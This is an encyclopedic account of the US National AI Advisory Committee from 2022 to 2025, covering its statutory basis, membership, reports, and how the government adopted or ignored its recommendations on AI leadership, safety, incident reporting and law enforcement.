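# The US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022–2025: reports, influence and fate

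## The committee's legal basis, members and way of working

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US President on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress created it in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense act. The same law set up the National AI Initiative, a federal program of AI research and coordination, and the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), a White House office to coordinate the program. The committee's first members, who began serving in the spring of 2022, included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, along with professors, heads of nonprofits and a union official.

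The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, administers the committee. The committee still exists in law, but NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated in July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings or current members, whose names NIST provides only on request.

### What an advisory committee can and cannot do

In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service overview, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 panels of this kind in fiscal year 2023, 58% of them required by statute. The 1972 act covers most groups that Congress, the President or an agency sets up to get advice from people outside the government. Such a group must file a charter before it meets, announce its meetings, open them to the public (with some exceptions), keep minutes and let people inspect its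 records.

The committee has no decision-making power. Under FACA, the function of advisory committees "should be advisory only" (U.S. Code, 2024), and the responsible official decides every matter they take up. An agency can ignore a recommendation without breaking any rule.

It is less clear whether the government must reply to the committee. The section that founded the committee doesn't require a reply. Elsewhere the Act requires the Interagency Committee, a group of officials that coordinates federal AI programs, to "take into consideration" the advisory committee's recommendations, along with existing reports and the views of universities, states and industry. Officials could meet that duty by reading the recommendations and setting them aside.

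Under FACA, within a year after a "Presidential advisory committee" submits a public report to the President, the President or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. FACA defines such a committee as one that "advises the President", and advising the President is the first duty that Congress gave NAIAC. Stuessy and Marchsteiner, however, call a panel "presidential" only if a President creates it by directive. They class panels that Congress requires as "statutory" and hold that only presidential panels trigger the report to Congress.

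The current regulations support the broader reading. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the definition covers any committee "authorized by the Congress or directed by the President to advise the President". The follow-up report was already required in the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the reporting and recordkeeping requirements for an advisory committee?* (2013). The plain wording of the law and the regulation seems a better guide here than the research service's classification. If that reading is right, the White House had to send Congress a response to the committee's first report by about mid-2024.

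Even on that reading, the committee has little leverage. The answer goes to Congress rather than to the committee, and it can consist solely of "reasons for inaction". The 2025 regulations also disclaim any right that an advisory committee or one of its members could enforce in court.

### Section 5104 of the Act

Section 5104 of the Act, codified at 15 U.S.C. 9414, sets out the committee's rules. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members. When setting up the committee, the Secretary must consult the White House science office, the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The committee advises the President and NAIIO.

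Its duties cover thirteen topics. Some are broad, such as American competitiveness in AI, the effects of AI on workers, legal accountability for AI systems, and the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". Five concern the Initiative itself: whether it is meeting its goals, whether it needs updating, how it divides its money and activities, whether its strategic plan works, and how well officials manage it. On paper, Congress wanted the committee to audit a federal program as much as to offer new ideas.

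Section 5104 also requires the committee's chair to establish a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement (NAIAC-LE). It covers bias, including the use of facial recognition by government authorities; data security; ways for police and industry to adopt AI without abuse; and legal standards on privacy, civil rights and disability rights. Unusually, the law requires this subcommittee to advise the President directly. It therefore falls outside the exemption from FACA's openness rules that generally applies to subcommittees reporting only to their parent committee.

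The first report to the President and ten committees of Congress fell due within a year of enactment, by 1 January 2022. After that the committee must report at least once every three years. Congress set no deadline for appointing anyone, however, and the timetable failed at once:

- In September 2021 Commerce set the committee up and asked for nominations, as it announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. (The committee's first report gives April 2022 as the date of establishment.)
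- On 1 January 2022 the legal deadline for the first report passed. The committee had no members.
- On 14 April 2022 Commerce named the first 27, a date that comes from BSA's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* (2022), a notice by the software trade association whose president was one of them.
- On 4 May 2022 they held their first meeting.
- In May 2023 they issued the Year One report, sixteen months after the deadline.

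Most of that delay was the government's. The members themselves needed a year, which is what the law had allowed for the whole process.

Under the U.S. Code's *Termination of advisory committees* section, an advisory committee ordinarily ends after two years unless the President or an agency renews it, or another law sets a different term. Congress exempted NAIAC from that rule, and Section 5104 gives the committee no end date. However, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter ends the wider Initiative ten years after 1 January 2021, so from January 2031 the committee would have no Initiative to advise on.

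Until then, the FACA regulations bar any agency head from terminating the committee, because a statute requires it. But the Secretary of Commerce could leave it idle by filling no seats and calling no meetings, and it would still legally exist. Section 5104 sets no number of seats, length of term or minimum number of meetings, and neither does FACA. A federal official must call or approve every meeting.

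### The members

The U.S. Department of Commerce gave the first members three-year terms, due to end in spring 2025. The Secretary could reappoint them for a second term. Members could claim travel costs, and the department described their service as voluntary. The chair was Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, a nonprofit that works on bias in AI. The vice chair was James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

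A year later, the Year One report (NAIAC, 2023) listed 26 people. Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation was the one person no longer listed. The breakdown below groups the 26 by the main employer in each biography.

| Sector | Members | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Credo AI, DataRobot, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Salesforce, SAS Institute, Vera, Workday |
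| Universities | 7 | Brooklyn Law School, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State, Rice, Stanford, UC San Diego |
| Nonprofits | 5 | AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, Data & Society, EqualAI, Special Competitive Studies Project |
| Trade associations | 1 | BSA |
| Labor | 1 | AFL-CIO Technology Institute |

Industry held 13 of the 26 seats, including the trade association's. All twelve companies build AI, sell it or supply its hardware and tools. No hospital, bank or manufacturer that only uses AI had a seat, although the law refers to "companies across diverse sectors". The law also lists federal laboratories and disability rights organizations as sources of members. None of the 26 members worked for either, though two had earlier been at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Commerce's 2021 call for candidates mentioned federal laboratories, but by 2023 the committee's description of itself no longer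 did.

FACA requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and requires safeguards against undue influence by "any special interest", but it sets no quotas that would settle whether half the seats is an imbalance. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that for panels Congress requires, balance is assessed when Congress drafts the law, so Commerce did not have to file the balance plan that an agency needs for its own panels.

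According to the committee, Commerce chose the members "in their individual capacity", not as delegates of their employers. Members who serve as individual experts usually count as special government employees, who file financial disclosures. Agencies do not check delegates for conflicts of interest, because delegates are expected to speak for the groups they represent.

How the committee made decisions matters more than the head count. It presented its first report as the consensus of all members, and under a consensus rule any sizable group can keep an item out. Industry members also held some of the drafting posts. Victoria Espinel, the president of BSA, chaired the working group on trustworthy AI, the theme that opens the report. The clearest sign of unease came from four members who wrote, in a joint statement printed with the report, that they wanted civil and human rights to come before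 "corporate concerns".

The membership list in NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) omits two earlier members, Yll Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project and Sayan Chakraborty of Workday. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced four new members in 2024: Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer then at the firm Arcadia; Christopher Howard of Arizona State University; Angie Cooper of Heartland Forward; and Beth Cobert, a former head of the Markle Foundation. Only Chopra held a company post at the time, so the additions tilted the committee slightly away from industry.

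### How a recommendation came about

In its first year the committee worked through five working groups, with each member serving on two. The groups took briefings from the White House and six federal departments and agencies, and heard outside experts, including the computer scientist Percy Liang and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten. FACA lets members gather facts and draft papers in private, but they must deliberate on the substance in meetings open to the public. Notice of these meetings had to be published at least 15 days ahead until the 2025 regulations cut this to seven.

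The committee relied on its members' own institutions. Apart from the Commerce Department, its hosts in the first year were Stanford and the SAS Institute, each of which employed a member. The Year One report's figures on how many agencies had failed to publish required AI documents come from a Stanford study that one member, the law professor Daniel Ho, wrote with Christie Lawrence and Isaac Cui. The report's acknowledgments list Lawrence and Cui among the people who supported the committee's work. The unpaid committee thus had access to research it could hardly have commissioned, but some of the evidence for its advice came from within the committee.

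The committee was also close to the offices that ran it. By law, NAIIO must give it technical and administrative support, and NIST handled its daily administration. The Year One report recommended more money for both offices and urged wider use, at home and abroad, of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

The AI RMF is a voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023, as Congress had instructed, to help organizations find and manage the risks of an AI system throughout its life. It lists the traits of trustworthy AI, which include being reliable, safe, secure, explainable, protective of privacy and "fair with harmful bias managed". The committee took its definitions of "trustworthy AI" and "AI system" from the framework. None of this makes the advice wrong, and the committee pointed to support for the framework from civil rights groups as well as industry. But when NIST's budget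 or the AI RMF later gained support, the committee had been advocating what its host agency already favored.

Under the FACA rules, anyone could file a written statement with the committee, but members of the public could speak only if the agency's guidelines allowed it. The four members who signed the joint statement thought the committee had engaged the public too little in its first year, and asked for "much more public engagement and public deliberation" in the next two. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* lists the nine subjects around which the committee had reorganized its working groups by June 2023. They included "Engagement, Education and Inclusion" and "Rights-Respecting AI". Both match themes in the joint statement, but NIST said the committee reorganized to explore AI's effects on the workforce, equity and society.

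The committee's speed was the other concern. ChatGPT and similar systems had reached the public while it was still writing its first report. In a personal note in that report, Paula Goldman of Salesforce hoped that the committee would release its insights "on an ongoing basis", and NIST announced in June that it would look for ways to work on shorter time frames. Meetings had been fairly rare until then. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *National AI Advisory Committee (US)* lists the July 2023 session as the sixth, or about one every three months.

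That summer the committee began to issue recommendations one at a time instead of saving everything for an annual volume. NIST's *NAIAC Document Archive* (2025) lists one from August 2023, on emerging economies, and at least four from October, on subjects that include government purchasing of AI and institutions for safer AI systems. The committee also issued findings and panel proceedings, which record what it learned without formally recommending anything. The archive calls these non-decisional documents and includes the Year Two report of May 2024 among them. However, NAIAC (2024), in a summary of its own output, counted that report as one of two annual reports and described it as a collection of the year's recommendations and panels.

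Separate recommendations let the committee react within months. They may also have weakened its limited influence over the White House, because FACA requires the President to respond to "a public report", and it is unclear whether a recommendation on a single subject counts as one.

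## The Year One report of May 2023 and what the government did with it

The Year One report recommends 24 actions under 14 objectives, in four themes: leadership in trustworthy AI (ten actions), research and development (three), the workforce (six) and international cooperation (five). Most of the actions would have the government organize, staff or fund its own work on AI. The report does not recommend any new law to regulate the companies that build AI.

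### What the committee asked for

In its opening recommendation, the committee asked the President to order at least three agencies to apply the AI RMF, then about four months old, and report their lessons within a year. It also suggested that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, could guide agencies to buy AI from contractors that had adopted the AI RMF or a similar framework. This would have given contractors a commercial reason to adopt a voluntary framework.

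Several proposals dealt with the White House. NAIAC reported that NAIIO had run on three full-time employees on loan from other agencies for most of its existence, and had lacked a director since August 2022. The committee asked for a director and at least six permanent staff. It also proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer, based in OMB or NAIIO, to make sure agencies followed the government's principles for trustworthy AI. Another proposal was for an Emerging Technology Council of cabinet members and senior White House officials, possibly led by the Vice President, that would give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security.

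The committee deliberately offered these overlapping proposals because it thought the right structure depended on relationships inside the White House. That was sensible advice, but having several alternatives also makes it easier to find one that matches what the government later did.

The call for a senior AI official in every agency had the best evidence behind it. A 2019 executive order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a Stanford study by Lawrence, Cui and committee member Ho, found that 36 of 40 cabinet-level and independent regulatory agencies had published no plan. It also found that 13 of 23 large agencies known to use AI had not published the inventory of AI use cases that a 2020 order required.

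NAIAC attributed much of this to weak leadership, since the existing rules let agencies hand the work to junior staff. But too few staff, or too little pressure from the President, would explain the agencies' failure to comply about as well. Even OMB, which has many senior officials, had missed a legal deadline for guidance on agencies' use of AI.

The committee wanted each agency to have a senior executive or political appointee with the authority to decide whether an AI tool was appropriate at all. An existing chief information officer could take on the job if given enough resources.

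Other requests were more expensive:

- **National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).** This would give researchers outside the big companies shared access to computing power and data. A federal task force had published a plan for it in January 2023, and the committee urged the White House to carry it out with Congress. It also warned against centralizing more power in industry along the way.
- **Multilateral AI Research Institute.** Congress would give the National Science Foundation (NSF) at least $60 million over five years to run a US-based institute with allied countries.
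- **Digital Service Academy.** This degree-granting university, modeled on the military academies, would start with 500 students, who would owe the government five years of work.
- **Civil rights enforcement.** The Justice Department would get at least $4.45 million more to investigate discrimination by algorithms. Its civil rights program on AI listed one attorney.

### The four members' dissent

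Committee members Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale had argued for building the committee's work on a rights-based framework, such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the White House science office issued in October 2022. The report refers to the Blueprint, but the four members called this "insufficient" in a joint statement, reprinted as Data & Society's *Member Perspective*.

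They welcomed many of the report's recommendations as useful for immediate needs, but they wanted Congress to legislate, starting with data privacy. They also wanted public interest audits, ways for people to obtain redress, and new protections for workers whose employers use algorithms to hire, monitor and fire them.

The industry members who contributed personal statements emphasized other points. Victoria Espinel of BSA praised the AI RMF as a tool for companies and urged the government to encourage its adoption. Sayan Chakraborty of Workday wanted "balanced frameworks" that build trust while leaving room for innovation, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that policy would improve once the government could measure AI better. Christina Montgomery of IBM favored regulation based on risk, though she also said that companies must sometimes ask whether to build a technology at all.

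The disagreement was over what should give civil rights principles force. Nobody in this exchange opposed civil rights, and the report's introduction lists core beliefs that closely follow the Blueprint's five principles: safe systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, notice, and recourse to a human. The four had a reasonable argument, because only the action on civil rights enforcement deals directly with making companies obey the law.

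### Comparing the advice with the order

The first official response did not commit the government to any action. In June 2023 NIST quoted Don Graves, the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, as looking forward to "considering the committee's recommendations". On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which gave tasks to agencies across the government. OMB followed on 28 March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10, which set rules for agencies' own use of AI.

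In its May 2024 impact sheet, NAIAC wrote that the order "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations". It listed eight: Chief AI Officers, a White House AI Council, adoption of the AI RMF across agencies, the NAIRR, easier immigration for experts, recruitment of AI talent, an international framework, and partnerships to build foundation models (large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many uses). The sheet cites no official or drafting record to support this claim.

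The table below compares all 24 actions with the order and M-24-10. "Adopted" means one of the two documents did the main thing the committee asked for. "Other form" covers partial adoption and different means to the same end.

| Year One action | Result | What the order or M-24-10 did |
|---|---|---|
| Senior AI leadership in each agency | Adopted | Chief AI Officers, governance boards, agency strategies |
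| Carry out existing laws and orders on AI | Adopted | Overdue OMB guidance, continued inventories |
| Plan for an AI-capable federal workforce | Adopted | Government-wide hiring drive and talent task force |
| Short-term AI talent | Adopted | Recruitment through existing technology programs |
| Deeper international alliances | Adopted | Wider engagement with allies on AI |
| Use of the AI RMF at home | Other form | Binding practices that drew on it, but no three-agency pilot |
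| Chief Responsible AI Officer | Other form | Interagency council chaired by OMB's director |
| Emerging Technology Council | Other form | White House AI Council, led by a deputy chief of staff |
| Task force for small and medium organizations | Other form | Support through small business programs |
| Civil rights enforcement | Other form | Coordination and training, but no new money |
| NAIRR | Other form | A pilot |
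| AI training and careers for federal staff | Other form | Training, but not the full set of career measures |
| Immigration reform | Other form | Smoother visa processing within existing quotas |
| AI RMF abroad | Other form | Its principles in plans for global standards and development |
| Fill vacant White House AI posts | Not adopted | No appointments |
| Six permanent staff for NAIIO | Not adopted | No staffing level |
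| Fund NIST's AI work | Not adopted | Needed money from Congress |
| Sociotechnical research base | Not adopted | No equivalent program |
| AI research observatory | Not adopted | No equivalent body |
| Modernize labor market data | Not adopted | Studies of AI and jobs, but no overhaul of the data |
| Digital Service Academy and college compact | Not adopted | Neither created |
| AI and climate coalition | Not adopted | Energy Department partnerships instead |
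| Fund the State Department's technology offices | Not adopted | Needed money from Congress |
| Multilateral AI Research Institute | Not adopted | Not created |

That makes five adopted, nine adopted in another form and ten not adopted. Some of these classifications are debatable. The NAIRR pilot, for instance, was a real step toward what the committee wanted and could be counted as adopted under a more generous standard.

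"Many" is therefore defensible, but two items on the impact sheet are overstated. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to draw on the AI RMF but did not require them to adopt it. No action in the Year One report proposes partnerships to build foundation models. NAIAC's wording for that item closely follows a passage in the order about the Energy Department's computers, so the committee seems to have worked backwards from the order to its own record.

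Cost explains much of the pattern in the table. A President can create a council or require an agency to name an official by executive order, but an academy, a research institute or a larger NIST budget needs money from Congress. The vacant White House posts are an exception, because the administration could fill them itself. An executive order cannot provide new funding, so the ten failures do not all show that the White House rejected the advice.

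The order also gave the four dissenters part of what they wanted. It required OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to derive some of them from both the Blueprint and the AI RMF. M-24-10 made those practices binding on agencies. These requirements went further than the committee's three-agency pilot, but they covered only the government's own AI.

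### Chief AI Officers: how much credit?

The committee's best claim to influence is the Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for AI in a federal agency. NAIAC had proposed that an executive order require agencies to designate such an official, and that an OMB memorandum then explain how to choose and empower that person. The government did almost exactly this. The executive order told OMB to issue guidance requiring a Chief AI Officer at each agency, and OMB's memorandum, M-24-10, gave agencies 60 days to name one.

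The committee's recommendation and M-24-10 also match in their details. The committee wanted senior executives in the post, and M-24-10 required that rank at the large agencies. Both allowed an existing official, such as a chief information officer, to take on the job. Both also made the officer responsible for promoting AI and managing its risks, and called for agency AI strategies.

A match this close would be strong evidence if the idea had been new, but most of its parts were already in circulation:

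- The 2020 order had told agencies to name officials responsible for carrying it out. The Year One report itself acknowledges that some agencies already had a chief AI officer or a responsible AI officer.
- The two-step method came from an earlier reform. A 2018 law on the use of evidence in policymaking required agencies to appoint chief data officers, and an OMB memorandum then set out the role. The committee named this as its model.
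- OMB already owed agencies a memorandum on AI. A law of 2020 required one, and NAIAC gave March 2022 as the expected date of the final version. On 4 May 2023, the month of the Year One report, the White House announced that OMB would publish draft guidance that summer.
- In July 2023 Senators Gary Peters and John Cornyn introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill to put a Chief AI Officer in every agency and create a council of them. It came after the committee's report and may have drawn on it, but it gave the White House another reason to act.

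The order gives no source for its Chief AI Officer provision, and neither the impact sheet nor NIST's announcement of the report quotes an official who attributes the provision to the committee. Most likely, OMB was going to write rules for agencies' use of AI anyway, and the committee contributed a detailed proposal for who should run them. The committee may have influenced the post's seniority or timing, but probably not whether the post was created.

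NAIAC has a weaker claim to credit for the White House AI Council. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an earlier panel created by Congress, proposed a White House technology council led by the Vice President. The Year One report cites the NSCAI's work, a failed Senate amendment of 2021 and a House measure of 2022 as earlier calls for a coordinating body. Yll Bajraktari, the NSCAI's former executive director, was by then a member of NAIAC. NAIAC also took its proposals for a Digital Service Academy and a reserve corps of technologists from the NSCAI, and cited the NSCAI in its proposal for the multilateral institute.

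The committee can claim little credit for the NAIRR beyond having endorsed it. It had asked the White House to carry out the plan of a separate body, the NAIRR task force, and the order directed NSF to launch a pilot consistent with the task force's recommendations.

An advisory committee can be useful even when it repeats other people's proposals. A group with members from Google, the AFL-CIO and Stanford can show a President that an idea has broad support, which may matter more than originality. But that kind of influence is hard to trace, and the committee's evidence for it is a list of government actions that resemble its recommendations.

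### What survived the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, which removed the legal basis for the White House AI Council. The revocation did not automatically rescind M-24-10, but three days later Trump signed a second order directing OMB to revise it.

OMB issued the replacement, memorandum M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. It kept the Chief AI Officers, their interagency council, the agency governance boards and the AI strategies. It put more emphasis on the officers' role in speeding up the use of AI, and it merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, "high-impact AI", which still carries minimum safeguards. The idea the committee had specified most fully thus outlasted the administration it advised. Support in both parties, visible in the Peters–Cornyn bill, probably helped it survive.

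The Year One report recommended that the government strengthen two federal hiring programs: 18F, a team of technologists who worked for agencies across the government, and the U.S. Digital Service. The new administration turned the Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service in January 2025 and closed 18F that March.

The NAIRR pilot continued. NSF had launched it in January 2024 with other agencies and with companies and nonprofits that contributed computing power, data and other resources. The Congress of 2023–24 did not pass a bill to make the NAIRR permanent, but the Trump administration backed the project in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and NSF then invited proposals for a center to operate it. The planned center is closer than the pilot under Biden's order to the lasting resource the committee had asked for.

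The AI RMF predated the order and did not depend on it. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency added a profile for generative AI to the framework in July 2024 and released a concept note in April 2026 for another profile, on critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The main text is under revision, and NIST's page *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still described the new version as in progress in August 2026. The page notes that the Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, described the new term as the government's preferred one in official documents. NIST's renamed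 topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name after an update on 30 September.

If NIST reads its instructions broadly, the revision may drop the requirement to manage harmful bias, which is part of the definition of trustworthy AI that the committee borrowed.

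## Recommendations of 2023 and 2024 on AI safety and law enforcement

After the Year One report, the committee wrote shorter papers on narrower subjects. NIST's archive lists 19 recommendation documents dated from August 2023 to September 2024, five of them on law enforcement, as well as more than a dozen non-decisional documents. Other subjects include AI literacy, government purchasing, job training, privacy and scientific research.

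In its Year Two report of May 2024, NAIAC summarized much of this advice and paired its Year One proposals with White House actions. It matched the four dissenting members' call for a rights-based approach with passages on civil rights and workers in Executive Order 14110. The committee thus counted the call as a success, although the four had complained that the committee did not take the approach far enough.

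### The statement on existential risk

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined leading AI scientists in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). That October, NAIAC wrote in its two-sentence statement *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out AI's potential benefits to society.

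The statement gives no reasons, but NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), a companion document from the same month, suggests some. Bias, privacy violations and other near-term risks "have already manifested", while experts disagree about how likely long-term risks are. Officials have limited time and money, and a dramatic but uncertain danger could divert both from people AI is already harming.

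The companion document still treats catastrophic risks as serious, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and superintelligent AI that acts against human values. It draws on an August 2023 hearing with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and IBM's Francesca Rossi. It also lists experts' suggestions, including licenses for certain AI systems, "kill switches" and classified research on losing control of AI. But these were only findings, and none of the recommendations summarized in the Year Two report proposes licenses or kill switches.

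There is little evidence that talk of extinction actually distracts people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the claim that such talk fuels hype and investment at the expense of present problems. They found no evidence that it had caused the investment boom, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had set off both the boom and the worry. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk.)

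In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and UK, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its present harms or benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophe headlines raised fears of catastrophe, but people stayed more worried about problems such as biased decisions and job losses.

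Neither result establishes what happens inside governments. A legislature can hold hearings on only one kind of risk even when the public worries about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

A more serious objection is that the committee warned against neglecting existing harms but not against neglecting possible catastrophes. A catastrophe that has never happened will always look more speculative than harm already on record, so officials who wait for comparable evidence may never prepare. The committee had heard this concern. The Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), submitted on 18 October 2023, the day before one of the committee's public meetings, said there was a significant chance that AI would threaten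 national security within three to ten years. The group wanted licenses for new frontier models (the most capable ones) and a registry of advanced chips.

Read literally, the committee's statement does not rank the risks and is compatible with spending heavily to address both. On that reading, almost anyone could agree with it, and it does not help a President decide how much to spend on either.

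### Reporting harm from AI systems

In November 2023, NAIAC recommended that the federal government pilot an adverse event reporting system for AI, similar to those in medicine, where hospitals and manufacturers report injuries linked to drugs and devices so that regulators can spot dangers that trials missed. According to the committee's summary, developers, organizations that deploy AI and users could all report "harmful post-deployment events".

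A month earlier, NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) had proposed a related body, the AI Lead Rapid Response Team. Several agencies would sponsor the team, which would catalog AI incidents. The committee modeled the proposal on cybersecurity, which already had policies and teams for responding to attacks.

The case for reporting is strong because nobody can test a general-purpose system for every use before release. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites the committee on one of the benefits, that reports can reveal new kinds of risk. The idea thus reached researchers, but the government does not appear to have built the pilot. In June 2025 Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* still urged policymakers to make such a system "a top priority". (Committee member Daniel Ho is a senior fellow at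 that institute.)

The federal government was still working on definitions for AI incident reporting in 2026. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, describes incident reporting as formal notification of a government body, typically by industry. The committee's idea was broader because it also gave users a way to report. A July bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would define an "artificial intelligence safety incident", a definition that federal reporting rules would need.

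Progress has been slow partly because a broad system could collect many reports of little value. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, preferred a focus on critical incidents and warned that reports could expose companies to lawsuits. A pilot would have been a cheap way to find out how serious these problems are.

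Two states have since imposed narrower reporting duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Both laws require developers to report a short list of grave events, whereas the committee had proposed a pilot reporting system open to many kinds of reporters and harms. That system would cover a biased hiring tool, for example, which would hardly count as a critical safety incident. The laws' resemblance to the proposal is not evidence that the committee influenced them, since incident reporting was already common in other industries.

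### The AI Safety Institute

The Year Two report wrongly presents the U.S. AI Safety Institute as a result of the committee's December 2023 recommendation. It describes the recommendation as advice to create an AI safety institute inside NIST and says the White House has "now" implemented it. The Vice President had already announced the institute in November, as a NIST timeline (2024) confirms.

NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) assumes the institute's existence and discusses what the institute would need to succeed, above all money. The committee wanted it to have enough funding to hire support staff and full-time researchers, obtain computing power and award substantial grants.

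It did not specify an amount, but its examples indicate the intended scale. The UK had announced an initial £100 million for its institute. Among the American examples, the National Center for Atmospheric Research had a budget of about $100 million, and the health research agency ARPA-H had $2.6 billion.

The committee also wanted the institute to lead the most important research itself. NIST was assembling a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups to help, and the committee thought the consortium's volunteers should not have sole charge of sensitive work. This was a useful safeguard, because some members would have a commercial interest in how the government tested their products.

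The suggested tasks included:

- methods for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), impact assessment and auditing
- standards for authenticating AI-generated content
- an observatory to track advances in AI and its uses, an idea carried over from the Year One report
- a "safe harbor" or "test bed" where organizations could share information about adverse events

The institute would develop tests and standards, and others would have to decide whether to require them. The list does not include the power to inspect a company's models or keep an unsafe one off the market.

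Congress gave the institute $10 million for fiscal year 2024, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. That was about a tenth of the atmospheric center's budget and less than a tenth of the UK's initial commitment. The institute therefore lacked the resources that the committee had mainly called for.

In May 2024 the committee considered what the institute should study. NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) draws on two panels with 15 experts. One of them, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, argues that safety depends on where and how people use a model as well as on the model itself. For example, a chatbot with no technical fault can still help a criminal write phishing emails. The committee concluded that AI safety should cover near-term and long-term risks, simple decision systems and frontier models, and social effects as well as technical failures.

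The committee cited figures showing that only 2% of AI research was on safety, and that 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked at what a system could do rather than at how people interacted with it or how it affected society. It asked the government to fund more research on safety and on these interactions and effects through NIST, the institute, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

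Janet Haven and Liz O'Sullivan, two of the four dissenters of 2023, helped prepare the document alongside members from IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. It is more even-handed than the statement on existential risk. The committee called the evidence for catastrophic risks "largely speculative" at that point, but it also warned against overemphasizing "any one dimension of risk", which implies that neither catastrophe nor bias should be ignored.

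This advice fails to set priorities. A $10 million budget cannot cover research on everything from welfare algorithms to bioweapons, and the committee did not suggest what the institute should do first if the larger budget never came.

The next administration narrowed the institute's focus. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its stated tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers to test their systems, evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assessing foreign AI systems, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

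The government kept a testing body at NIST, as the committee had wanted, but dropped the word "safety" from its name and most of the social questions from its stated mission. The committee has a better claim to have influenced a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act of April 2024, which would have established the institute in law. NAIAC reported that the bill's backers had cited its work as a foundation. The bill did not pass in that Congress.

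### Law enforcement and the AI use case inventory

The Commerce Department finalized the membership of NAIAC's law enforcement subcommittee, NAIAC-LE, in April 2023, more than two years after Congress required the subcommittee, and work began that August. An archived NAIAC web page lists its ten members, who included an assistant police chief from Miami, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, and Palantir's head of AI. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, chaired the subcommittee.

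It first targeted the AI use case inventory, the public list of AI uses that each federal agency must keep. The 2020 order that required the inventories excluded classified or sensitive uses, as well as AI inside common commercial products such as word processors and map navigation. Guidance from the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of senior federal technology officials, applied these exceptions.

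An agency could use either exclusion to leave facial recognition out of its inventory. It could call the tool's use in investigations sensitive or, if it had bought the software off the shelf, classify it as a common commercial product, like a word processor. American Police Beat (2024) reported that the Justice Department's inventory had omitted both facial recognition and license plate readers. The exclusions drew more scrutiny after the FBI disclosed that it used Rekognition, Amazon's software for analyzing images and video.

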